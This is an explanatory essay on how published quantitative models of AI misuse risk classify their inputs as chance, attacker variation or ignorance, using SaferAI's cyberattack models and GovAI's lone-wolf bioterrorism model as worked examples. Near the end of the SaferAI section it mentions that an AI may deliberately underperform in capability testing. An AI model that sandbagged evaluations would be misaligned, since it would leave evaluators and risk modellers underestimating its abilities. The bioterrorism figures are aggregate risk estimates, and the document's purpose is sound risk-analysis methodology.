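# How published quantitative models of AI misuse and misalignment risk classify their inputs

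## What a probability in a risk model can stand for

Quantitative models of AI risk estimate the harm that people might do with AI, or that AI systems might do against their developers' wishes. Researchers have published models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, bioterrorism, and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals nobody intended them to have). Governments and AI companies can compare the results with a limit on tolerable harm, or use them to decide which defences to fund first. The field is young and has few historical records to draw on, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) identify as an immediate obstacle in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Modellers often ask experts instead.

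The numbers that experts supply are usually called probabilities, but they can mean quite different things. One might be a success rate over hundreds of attacks, while another might be someone's confidence in a claim that is either true or false. Modellers multiply both in the same way. The distinction often doesn't affect the average yearly loss, but it can greatly change the chance of a disaster in a given year, by a factor of nearly eight even in a toy case with 20 attacks a year.

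### The common form of the models

Models of misuse mostly share one formula:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × success probability × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses these four factors. The number of actors times the number of attempts per actor gives the attempt rate, which is the number of attacks started in a period. The success probability is the chance that an attack succeeds once started. Modellers often split the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then taking control of it, and give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

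Suppose four groups each launch five attacks a year, one attack in twenty succeeds, and each success costs $1 billion. The formula gives an expected annual loss of 4 × 5 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $1 billion. This is the average yearly harm that the model implies, and the harm in an actual year may differ greatly from it. If the 5% is exactly right and the attacks are independent, more than a third of years have no loss, and a few have losses of $4 billion or more. An exceedance probability is the chance that harm in a given period reaches or passes a stated amount.

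Uplift is the change in an input, or in the total, when attackers have AI assistance. If AI raised the success probability here from 5% to 7% and changed nothing else, the uplift in expected annual loss would be $400 million.

Other models multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises. Murray and colleagues quote one from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), which multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows from the misuse. Arguments about misaligned AI often have this structure too, with premises about what future systems will be like.

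Most modellers give each input a range or a full distribution, rather than a single value, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for every input at random from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results also form a distribution, and what it describes depends on what the input distributions described.

### Chance, differences among attackers, and ignorance

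A range such as "between 1% and 21%" can express at least three things.

A probability in a risk model can reflect chance variation from one event to the next, which remains even when the underlying rates are known. Someone who knows that 5% of attacks succeed still cannot say whether the next one will. Risk analysts call this stochastic or aleatory uncertainty.

A probability can reflect variability among attackers, who differ in skill, means and intent. For example, most groups might succeed once in a hundred tries and a few once in five. A modeller could know this mix exactly and still need a range to describe it.

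A probability can also reflect ignorance of a fixed fact, which analysts call epistemic uncertainty. For example, all groups might have the same success rate, which is 1% if a widely used defence works well against AI-assisted attacks and 21% if it doesn't. If nobody knows whether the defence works well, the probabilities assigned to the two rates are credences, a person's degrees of belief.

One input often contains more than one of these. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from limited records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain. Similarly, the outcome of each attack in a risk model is random, and the modeller has had to guess the success rate.

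### Probability of frequency

Two engineers working on nuclear plant safety settled on a vocabulary for this decades ago. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin from the old quarrel between people who take probability to be the result of repeated trials and people who take it to be a state of knowledge. They hold that both sides are right and are talking about different things under one name. So they reserve "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials, including trials that exist only as a thought experiment, and "probability" for degree of belief. ("Credence" is the less ambiguous word for the latter.)

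Kaplan and Garrick use frequencies to set a scale for degrees of belief. In their example, a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, and a probability of 0.632 is defined as the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower. Someone equally confident that a horse will win tomorrow can then give that one-off event a probability of 0.632, without imagining the race run many times.

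Kaplan and Garrick's central device is a "probability of frequency", which combines credence and frequency. They distinguish two questions about a coin. The first is how confident you are that the next toss will land heads, and the answer is a single number. The second is what fraction of 10,000 tosses will be heads, and the answer is a curve that spreads your credence over all the possible frequencies. The single number is the curve's average, so you can calculate it from the curve, but you can't recover the curve from the number alone.

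If an attack's success probability is 1% with credence 0.8 and 21% with credence 0.2, the average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. That average is correct for any question about one attack but can be wrong for a question about 20 attacks, and this difference is the main thing to understand when classifying inputs.

Kaplan and Garrick apply the same idea to whole models. They object to defining risk as probability times consequence because this equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* describes this definition as often used. Kaplan and Garrick first ask for a risk curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. They then say that one curve is also too little, since the analyst does not know the true frequencies, and ask for a family of curves with a credence attached to each. Touzet and colleagues report a similar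 ranking by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in which a single curve mixes natural variability with gaps in knowledge, while a family of curves also shows how confident the analyst is.

Variation within a population counts as frequency. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) groups it with coin flips, among the things that exist in the world and that someone could in principle measure. But a curve describing this variation can also express credence about one member of the population. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of power plants that differ in how often their turbines shut down unexpectedly. Analysts first draw a curve of how the shutdown rate varies from plant to plant. They then use the same curve as their starting credence about a particular plant's unknown rate, and revise it with that plant's own record. Similarly, a distribution of skill among hackers can describe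 the whole population or express credence about one group's skill.

### The redraw test

A modeller cannot tell what an input means from the numbers alone, but can ask whether each quantity would be drawn again or stay the same if the event were repeated.

The modeller has to say whether a repetition means another attack, another attacker or another year, because that determines which inputs are drawn again. Whether an attack succeeds is drawn again for each attack, while an unknown fact about a defence stays the same through every attack on it. An attacker's skill is drawn again for each new attacker but stays the same when the same attacker tries again. In the chain from Wisakanto and colleagues, the existence of a dangerous capability stays the same across all would-be attackers, while each of them decides separately whether to misuse it. If a simulation drew the existence of the capability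 again for each attacker, it would exist for some of them and not for others.

The redraw test does not quite match the usual definition of the two kinds of uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory otherwise. By that definition, the next attacker's skill might count as epistemic, since a good intelligence service could find it out in advance, even though the attacker after that would have a different level of skill. The redraw test checks whether a value carries over from one event to the next, because that is what matters for the arithmetic of a simulation.

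Some quantities are neither redrawn nor constant. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers making attempt 101 have learned from their first hundred failures. The success probability therefore rises, and a model that treats attempts as independent and identical will understate the chance that one eventually succeeds. The test still identifies such cases, because neither answer fits.

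### Twenty attacks a year

An example small enough to calculate exactly shows the effect on the results. There are 20 attacks a year, and each successful attack costs $1 billion. As above, the success probability is 1% with credence 0.8 and 21% with credence 0.2. We first assume that this uncertainty is ignorance of a fixed fact, so the same value applies to every attack.

If the true chance that an attack succeeds is 1%, the chance that all 20 attacks fail is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance of at least one success. If the true chance is 21%, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.79²⁰, or less than 1%, and the chance of at least one success is 99.1%. Weighting the two results by their credences gives 0.8 × 18.2% + 0.2 × 99.1% = 34.4%. The chance of four or more successes is calculated with the same weights, and practically all of it comes from the 21% case.

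Now suppose a modeller draws a new success probability for each attack. Each attack then has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%.

| Success probability | Expected annual loss | At least one success | Four or more successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known to be 1% | $0.2 billion | 18.2% | 0.004% |
| Known to be 21% | $4.2 billion | 99.1% | 63.1% |
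| Unknown, held fixed within each simulated year | $1 billion | 34.4% | 12.6% |
| Drawn afresh for each attack | $1 billion | 64.2% | 1.6% |

The top two rows are a small family of risk curves in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and the third is their weighted average. The bottom row has the same expected loss as the third, but redrawing turns a probably quiet future with a one-in-five chance of a very bad one into a future of steady, moderate losses. It nearly doubles the chance of some loss and cuts the chance of a $4 billion loss in a year to about an eighth.

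Even when the modeller holds the probability fixed, readers can also mistake expected losses for actual ones. Many simulations draw one success probability per run and multiply it by the other inputs, without simulating whether individual attacks succeed. In this example, 80% of runs would return $0.2 billion and 20% would return $4.2 billion. These are expected losses under two hypotheses, and the spread between them reflects uncertainty about the average loss. A reader who takes them for losses in actual years will conclude that there is a 20% chance of losing $4 billion or more. The correct figure is 12.6%, because even if the true probability is 21%, more than a third of years would have three successes or fewer. The same reader would also think that some loss is certain every year, although the chance of a year with none is 65.6%, and that the most common loss is $0.2 billion, which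 cannot occur because each success costs $1 billion.

A two-level simulation avoids the confusion by also simulating the attacks, inside a loop over the unknown facts. But *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) uses simple examples to argue that labelling and separating the two kinds of uncertainty can itself lead people to misread the bounds on a probability.

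### When redrawing is right

Redrawing the success probability for every attack can be correct. Suppose four in five attackers in a large pool are unskilled and succeed 1% of the time, while one in five is skilled and succeeds 21% of the time. If the year's 20 attacks come from 20 attackers picked at random, each attacking once, the success probability is drawn afresh for every attack, and 64.2% and 1.6% are correct. Holding one value fixed for the year would amount to assuming that the 20 attackers are either all skilled or all unskilled.

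The assumption that each attacker attacks only once affects the result. If four attackers make five attempts each, skill varies between attackers but stays the same across each attacker's attempts. The chance of at least one success is then 54.3%, and the chance of four or more is 4.4%. If a single attacker launches all 20 attacks, the figures are 34.4% and 12.6%, the same as for the unknown fact. So a modeller who multiplies actors by attempts per actor and keeps only the product loses information needed to calculate the tail of the distribution.

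A single attacker each year and an unknown fact give different results from the second year on, because a new attacker arrives but the fact stays the same. Over ten years, the chance of no successful attack is about 0.004% if the success probability changes with every attack, 1.5% if it changes every year, and 10.7% if one unknown value holds throughout. The expected total is $10 billion in all three cases. The chance that the total is $20 billion or more is about 0.3% if the probability changes with every attack and 20% if it never changes.

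The two cases also differ in how a year's results should change the estimate. If the success probability is one unknown fact, a year in which all 20 attacks fail is strong evidence for the lower value. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in light of evidence, the credence that it is 21% falls from 20% to about 0.3%, and the next year's expected loss falls from $1 billion to about $0.21 billion. If the attackers differ and the modeller already knows the mix, the same result was luck, and the expected loss stays at $1 billion.

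### What survives a wrong classification

According to a report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, some analysts think that when a category is ambiguous, the choice is unimportant if it does not affect what decision-makers learn from the study. This standard is sensible, and for the common form of AI risk model, we can say fairly precisely when it is met.

When a model multiplies independent inputs, the expected annual loss depends only on the average of each input, because the average of the product equals the product of the averages. A success probability that averages 5% therefore gives the same expected loss whether it reflects chance, differences among attackers or an expert's uncertainty.

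Redrawing a fixed but unknown success probability for each attack overstates the chance of at least one success whenever there are two or more attacks. With n attacks and success probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This curves upward in p, so its average over several values of p is higher than its value at the average p. Redrawing p for each attack gives the lower figure, and so understates the chance that every attack fails.

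The spread of total losses, by contrast, is larger when one unknown p covers all the attacks. Let m be the average success probability and V the variance of p, which measures how widely its possible values scatter. If p is redrawn for each attack, the number of successes has variance n × m × (1 − m). If all the attacks share one unknown p, the variance is larger by n × (n − 1) × V. In the example, this raises the standard deviation of the yearly loss from $0.97 billion to $1.84 billion. The added term grows roughly with the square of the number of attacks, because an error in the shared p affects every attack and does not average out as chance does. It therefore dominates over long periods, and for a ten-year total the two standard deviations are $3.1 billion and $16.3 billion.

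The reassuring result about the average depends on the inputs being independent. It fails when there is a shared unknown, meaning one uncertain fact that affects several inputs at once. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates two ways this dependence can arise. The events themselves may be linked, so that one failure makes another more likely. Or the events may be independent, but the analyst's estimates of their probabilities are linked because they rest on the same knowledge.

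Suppose the number of attacks is also uncertain, with credence 0.8 in 10 a year and 0.2 in 60, which again averages 20. If it is independent of the success probability, the expected loss is still $1 billion. But both may depend on, for example, how capable the AI systems available to attackers turn out to be, since people are more likely to attempt an attack that they expect to work. If there are 10 attacks when the success probability is 1% and 60 when it is 21%, the expected number of successes is 0.8 × 10 × 1% + 0.2 × 60 × 21% = 2.6, and the expected loss is $2.6 billion. The average of each input is unchanged, but multiplying the averages now underestimates the expected loss by a factor of 2.6.

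## SaferAI's cyberattack models: what the simulated losses mean

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied the four-factor formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments by phishing to a state hacking unit that steals missile designs. For each scenario, they simulate the yearly loss in dollars under three assumptions: attackers get no real help from AI, they have the best AI of October 2025, or they have an AI that reliably solves every task in two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.

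Each simulation produces a curve over dollar amounts that shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual cost, not what a particular year might cost.

### What happens in one run

For each input, an expert gives a best guess and a range. The range shows uncertainty about an average, such as the mean success rate over many attempts. Nine human cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. The estimates for attackers without AI also have ranges, and come mostly from past incidents and industry statistics.

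The software fits a curve to each set of answers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success, it uses a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value. One run of the simulation then has four steps:

1. The computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
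2. It draws one value for each input from that expert's curves.
3. It multiplies these values, including one success probability for each step of the attack.
4. It records the product as that run's yearly loss.

The models do not simulate individual attacks. If a run draws 100 attacks and an overall success probability of 2%, the run has exactly two successes, although a real year with the same rates might have none or five.

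Murray and colleagues state in the methodology paper that "all randomness reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters, not run-to-run outcome variability." In a footnote, they list a two-level simulation, which would also simulate the attacks, among the extensions they left out to keep a first version simple. Leaving it out doesn't bias the average loss, but because each run returns an expected annual loss, the distribution across runs shows uncertainty about that expected loss, not how much actual losses would vary. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues correctly label their main uncertainty chart as a distribution for "mean annual total risk".

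### Expected losses and actual years

Some wording in the methodology paper implies that the simulation shows more than this. In the abstract, Murray and colleagues offer claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", and they later give the "large natural variation of risk outcomes" as a reason for running Monte Carlo simulations. The simulation they describe does not include that variation. An example in their introduction, being 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, does fit the procedure.

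A scenario with 0.1 expected successes a year and $10 billion in damage each time has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. About 90% of years have no loss, and the rest have a loss of $10 billion or more. But if the experts know every input exactly, every run of the simulation returns $1 billion, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a loss of about $1 billion is certain.

Adding uncertainty about the inputs doesn't fix this. Suppose the experts give equal credence to 0.02 and 0.18 expected successes a year, which still averages 0.1. Half the runs return $0.2 billion and half return $1.8 billion. If attacks succeed independently of each other, the comparison with actual years looks like this:

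| Yearly loss | Share of simulation runs | Chance in an actual year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than $0.1 billion | 100% | 9.2% |
| More than $1 billion | 50% | 9.2% |
| More than $5 billion | 0% | 9.2% |

If read as a forecast of actual losses, the simulation overstates the chance of exceeding a low limit and understates the chance of exceeding a high one. A regulator with a limit of $5 billion would see no runs above it, although actual losses have about a one in eleven chance of exceeding it each year.

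This matters more in scenarios where fewer attacks succeed. If an average of N attacks succeed each year, independently and at equal cost, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is its average divided by the square root of N. With 10,000 successes a year this is 1% of the average, and with 0.1 it is more than 300%. So the mistake is small for a common crime like invoice fraud, at least as far as chance is concerned. It is large for a state attack that cuts power to about a million customers by opening breakers at some 30 substations at once, if such attacks succeed less than once a year.

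Even for common crimes, annual losses can vary. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments and victims' costs can fluctuate wildly between years. Such a change affects thousands of attacks together, so it doesn't average out within the year, and the simulation also omits it.

The damage input has a similar problem. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, for a mean of about $11 million. An expert who knows this mix would correctly answer "$11 million" with a narrow range, but the simulation would then never show a billion-dollar attack. An expert who pictured a typical attack would answer "$1 million" and miss more than 90% of the expected loss.

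Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both SaferAI papers. In the methodology paper, they say that their estimates cover uncertainty around the mean and probably understate total risk where a few events cause much of the harm. In the cyber report, they identify damage per attack as an input likely to follow this pattern, and suggest modelling the extreme cases separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, rather than the expected harm. The methodology paper's abstract offers such probabilities, but the procedure doesn't yet produce them.

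### The results, and two scenarios where AI seems to help defenders

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 cause a higher expected loss than attackers without AI. Phishing by amateurs shows the largest increase. Expected losses are higher still with an AI that solves every benchmark task. The modellers found no single input that drives the increase across scenarios, and no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones.

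The exceptions are state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected loss falls when attackers get current AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two causes. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would cause friction and could mislead skilled attackers. They also often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

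The second cause is the formula for the mean of a PERT distribution, which is (a + 4m + b)/6 for lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b. Suppose the baseline values for the number of attacking groups are 1, 10 and 199, with the highest value so large because the number is very uncertain. The mean is (1 + 40 + 199)/6 = 40. A simulated expert then estimates 5, 12 and 25 groups with AI, for a mean of (5 + 48 + 25)/6 = 13. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by two-thirds, and the expected loss falls with it.

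Beta distributions can do the same. Two experts may both think that the most likely success rate for a step is 5%, but the fitted curve might have a mean of 12.5% for an expert who is quite unsure and 6.1% for one who is fairly sure. The effects multiply across inputs. If the means of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage all drop by a fifth, the expected loss drops by about half.

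The average should depend on the range, because an expected loss should count any chance of 199 groups. But the two ranges are inconsistent. Someone who can't say whether there are 10 groups today or 150 can't be confident that there would be between 5 and 25 if they had AI, unless AI would drive most of them away. Most of the uncertainty about today's number should carry over to the AI-assisted number, but the simulated experts' estimates leave it out. So the reported falls in risk reflect both a judgment about AI and how wide the ranges happened to be.

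A wider range can also raise the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues find that uncertainty grows as the assumed AI gets more capable in almost all the scenarios. If the best guess stayed at 10 groups and the upper value rose from 199 to 379, the mean would rise from 40 to 70. Some of the reported increase in risk may therefore come from experts knowing less about more capable AI. Better evidence could shrink that part of the increase even if attackers' behavior didn't change.

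The width of a range also depends on who gives it. Murray and colleagues checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, and found a correlation of 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the human estimates implied far larger increases in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. The human distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the runs. Ranges explain only part of the difference, because the simulated experts also gave lower estimates, by up to 70%, for the numbers of attackers and attempts and for damage. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues accept that the totals for those scenarios may be systematically too low.

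SaferAI calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It thinks the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. I would be more cautious about those comparisons too, because a difference in the width of the ranges can reverse a comparison between two levels of AI.

### One unknown behind several steps

An AI that solves a benchmark task may not be able to help with a real attack. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access). How well the results carry over to real attacks is unknown, and this same uncertainty affects every step of an attack that uses AI.

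The simulation nevertheless draws each step's success probability separately. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert thinks each has a 90% chance of success if benchmark skills carry over and a 10% chance if they don't. The expert considers the two possibilities equally likely. The average for each step is 0.5, so separate draws give the whole attack an average chance of success of 0.5³, or 0.125. But the three probabilities should be high together or low together. The correct average is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 0.365, nearly three times as high.

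Separate draws also distort the distribution. This expert sees an even chance that 73% of attacks succeed, but with separate draws all three steps come out high in only one run in eight. Most runs mix high and low values, which the expert considers impossible.

The error is smaller when the expert is less uncertain. If six steps each succeed either 60% or 80% of the time, the average chance that all six succeed is 11.8% with separate draws and 15.4% with a shared draw.

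Apostolakis and Kaplan made the general point in *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (1981), which concerns the safety of technical systems. If two identical components have the same unknown failure probability, the average chance that both fail is the variance of that probability plus the square of its mean. An analyst who draws the probability separately for each component leaves out the variance and underestimates the risk. Nuclear engineers call this link between estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covers it in guidance written to complement a report by the US nuclear regulator.

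Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the usual correction goes too far because analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated. They say that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic and still conservative. They are discussing components whose failure rates come from a common distribution. Separate draws are right if that distribution describes real differences between components, as they are for attackers picked at random from a mixed pool. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a single fact about what benchmarks measure.

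### What conditional estimates and single-expert sampling achieve

Two features of SaferAI's method might seem to solve this problem. Experts estimate each step assuming that the previous step succeeded. They also assume a given benchmark score, which Murray and colleagues say helps to account for links between steps.

Both assumptions are useful. Attackers who have broken into a network are probably more skilled than those who failed, and therefore more likely to manage the next step. Asking only about the attackers who got that far accounts for this. Fixing the benchmark score removes any doubt about which test tasks the AI can solve. But the expert still doesn't know what solving those tasks means for real attacks, and that doubt affects the answers for all the steps. Even if 0.1 and 0.9 in the example are the success rates among attackers who completed the previous step, the averages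 are still 0.125 and 0.365.

An expert answering conditional questions could get the correct average by treating success at the first step as evidence that benchmark skills carry over, and raising the probabilities for the later steps. The three answers would then be 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, whose product is 0.365. That would be sensible for predicting the outcome of one attack whose progress the expert is watching. But SaferAI's prompts ask for a mean success rate over many attempts, and some attackers completing the first step is only weak evidence about that rate.

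The second feature is that each run takes all its values from one expert, which preserves disagreement between experts. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert is certain that each step succeeds 90% of the time while another is certain that the figure is 10%. Half the runs use the first expert's values and half use the second's, so the average probability that all three steps succeed is the correct 0.365. If the computer picked an expert at random for each step, the average would be 0.125.

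Now suppose that the two experts discuss the question and both end up undecided between 90% and 10%. Their combined belief is unchanged, but the simulated average falls from 0.365 to 0.125. The procedure treats a shared unknown as one quantity when experts disagree about it, but as several independent ones when each expert is unsure. The human experts discussed their estimates before giving final ones. The simulated experts did not, but their answers varied less than the humans', so there was less disagreement for the sampling to preserve.

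Some evidence suggests that experts disagree about how far benchmark results carry over. When Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated estimates for the methodology paper, the simulated experts thought an AI that could solve all of Cybench would be much less useful to attackers than the human experts did. They explained that Cybench contains only competition puzzles.

This unknown affects only the attacks that use AI. Drawing it separately for each step lowers the AI-assisted loss without changing the baseline, so AI's uplift looks smaller than the experts' beliefs imply. But the baseline also has unknowns that its steps share. Attackers publish little about their failures and many victims don't report attacks, so the same gaps in the data may distort the success rates of several steps.

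The methodology paper describes two possible corrections: adding a common cause to the model or linking the draws statistically. Murray and colleagues left both out of the cyber models for simplicity. They also left out the link between the success probability and the number of attackers, although they expect that a higher probability would attract more attackers.

Some unknowns affect all nine scenarios. Evaluators may have failed to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI may have deliberately underperformed in testing. Murray and colleagues expect that, if they modelled this possibility, its estimated probability would matter more than any other parameter. Underestimating an AI's abilities would also make the estimated losses too low in all nine scenarios, so these errors wouldn't cancel out when the expected losses are added up.

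## GovAI's lone-wolf bioterrorism model: differences among would-be attackers

Each of SaferAI's scenarios has one type of attacker with an average success rate. That works less well for bioterrorism, because few people could carry it out, few would want to, and the risk depends on how much those two groups overlap. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report written at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates ability and intent separately. The report covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist group, who try to start an epidemic (more than 10,000 deaths within three years) with an engineered virus.

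### From people to deaths

Righetti multiplies six inputs and gives some of them different values for three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and other people who could afford the equipment.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
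| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled to the world |
| Share who could make the virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Expert and forecaster survey, earlier expert estimates |
| Share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Records of past plots and other crimes, survey |
| People who would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Historical cases, rates of other violence, survey |
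| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Conversations with experts |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

Multiplying the top three rows gives 19,500 biologists, 52,000 science graduates and 26,000 others who could carry out an attack, or 97,500 people in total. Righetti's simulation gives a similar total of 89,000, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. Multiplying each group by its rate of intent gives a 0.77% chance per year that a capable person tries, or about one attempt in 130 years. A fifth of that is 0.15%, which matches Righetti's reported yearly probability of an epidemic.

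The laboratory success rates average over people who differ widely. Righetti surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. The median estimate was that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months' work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month, about a third last three months and 8% last a year. By his calculation, those who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the successes among science graduates.

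For the practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police, Righetti looks at how often other difficult crimes succeed. Lone terrorists obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 21 of 82 recorded attempts. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates span a wide range, and he chooses a value within it by judgment.

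Righetti estimates a 16% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that a suitable pathogen is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The 40% expresses uncertainty about a fixed fact that is the same for every attacker, whereas the attacker's choice and the spread can differ between attacks. Survey answers about this fact clustered at two extremes, so almost no respondent's view was close to the average. But with one capable attempt in 130 years, a second attack would rarely come soon enough for the shared fact to affect the results much.

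The range for deaths, 100,000 to 10 million, mostly reflects how much epidemics vary in size, so knowing more about attackers would not shrink it. The average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the estimates Righetti compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

### The headline, and a year with an attack

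Righetti then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is a randomised trial showing that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise an influenza-like virus by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. The second is a panel of judges rating AI-assisted attack plans 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory".

In its online abstract, GovAI reports that the yearly probability of an epidemic would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion in damages. These probabilities match the median answers of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model. Righetti's own estimates in the full report are higher, with the probability rising from 0.15% to 1.05% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

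An expectation of 10,000 deaths a year doesn't describe any likely year. At 0.6%, 994 years in 1,000 have no such epidemic, and the other six have an average of about 1.7 million deaths each. Even a year with an attack would usually have no epidemic. On Righetti's inputs, four in five attacks by capable people fail to take off, and the fifth kills 2.5 million people on average. The expected toll of an attack is therefore 500,000, which is again far from either outcome. (GovAI's model of computer worms also combines rare events with very large losses.)

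Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But that definition only describes an amount of harm, and every epidemic in the model exceeds it, including those that could happen without AI. AI makes such an epidemic more likely, so a useful limit on harm would have to include an acceptable probability.

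Righetti's expected deaths are also too low for his inputs. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000 because he uses the median of his simulation runs. An expected loss is the mean, which is higher here because a few runs have very high losses. If the runs follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve common for products of many factors), his median and 90% range imply a mean of about 8,000 deaths a year today. The same method gives about 58,000 for the AI scenario, where he reports 14,000.

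The 90% range for today's deaths, 146 to 35,000 a year, is also hard to interpret. Each run multiplies an uncertain yearly probability by one possible epidemic size, so the range combines uncertainty about the average with chance variation between epidemics. It therefore doesn't measure either Righetti's uncertainty about the average loss or how much losses would vary from year to year.

Much of the increase in the AI scenario comes from assumptions about people other than those in the trial. We can see this by changing the central values one step at a time:

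| Cumulative change | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% among science graduates | 0.47% |
| It also rises from 20% to 40% among biologists, and from 0.05% to 1% among others | 0.68% |
| Intent also doubles among science graduates and others | 1.13% |

The last figure is slightly above Righetti's 1.05% because it comes from central values instead of a simulation. The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest reflects his judgment about what else would change if AI were that helpful.

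### What "10% can do it" might mean

A 10% success rate can describe a population, the luck of each attempt, or someone's credence. Suppose there are ten attempts. The chance of at least one success depends on which meaning is correct and on who makes the attempts:

| Meaning of "10%" | Ten random people try once each | One random person tries ten times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person in ten always succeeds and the rest never do | 65% | 10% |
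| Everyone succeeds in one attempt out of ten, by luck | 65% | 65% |
| There is a 10% credence that everyone can do it, and otherwise nobody can | 10% | 10% |

The expected number of successes is one in all six cases. When one person in ten is capable, the chance that a group of ten people all lack the skill is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If one person makes all ten attempts, the chance that they lack the skill is 90%.

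Evidence can distinguish between some of these meanings. A trial in which 11 of 100 people succeed rules out the case where either everyone can do the task or nobody can. But if each person tries only once, the trial can't show whether the 11 were more skilled than the others or just luckier.

For a single attempt, all three meanings give 10%. Righetti's model implies so few capable attempts that repeated tries hardly affect the yearly probability. Differences among people still matter to his result because attackers are self-selected.

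### People who try are not a random sample

Multiplying average skill by average intent gives the right number of capable attackers only if the two are uncorrelated. Otherwise the estimate omits their covariance, so it is too low if skilled people are more likely to try an attack and too high if they are less likely to.

Separating people into three groups makes Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a capable attempt more than six times higher. If he had pooled all 220 million people, average intent would be 0.012 per million per year, and applying that to the 97,500 capable people would give a 0.12% chance. With separate groups, the chance is 0.77%. The difference comes mainly from the biologists, who are fewer than one in a thousand of the people but contribute about three-quarters of the baseline risk, because Righetti gives them both the highest skill and the highest intent.

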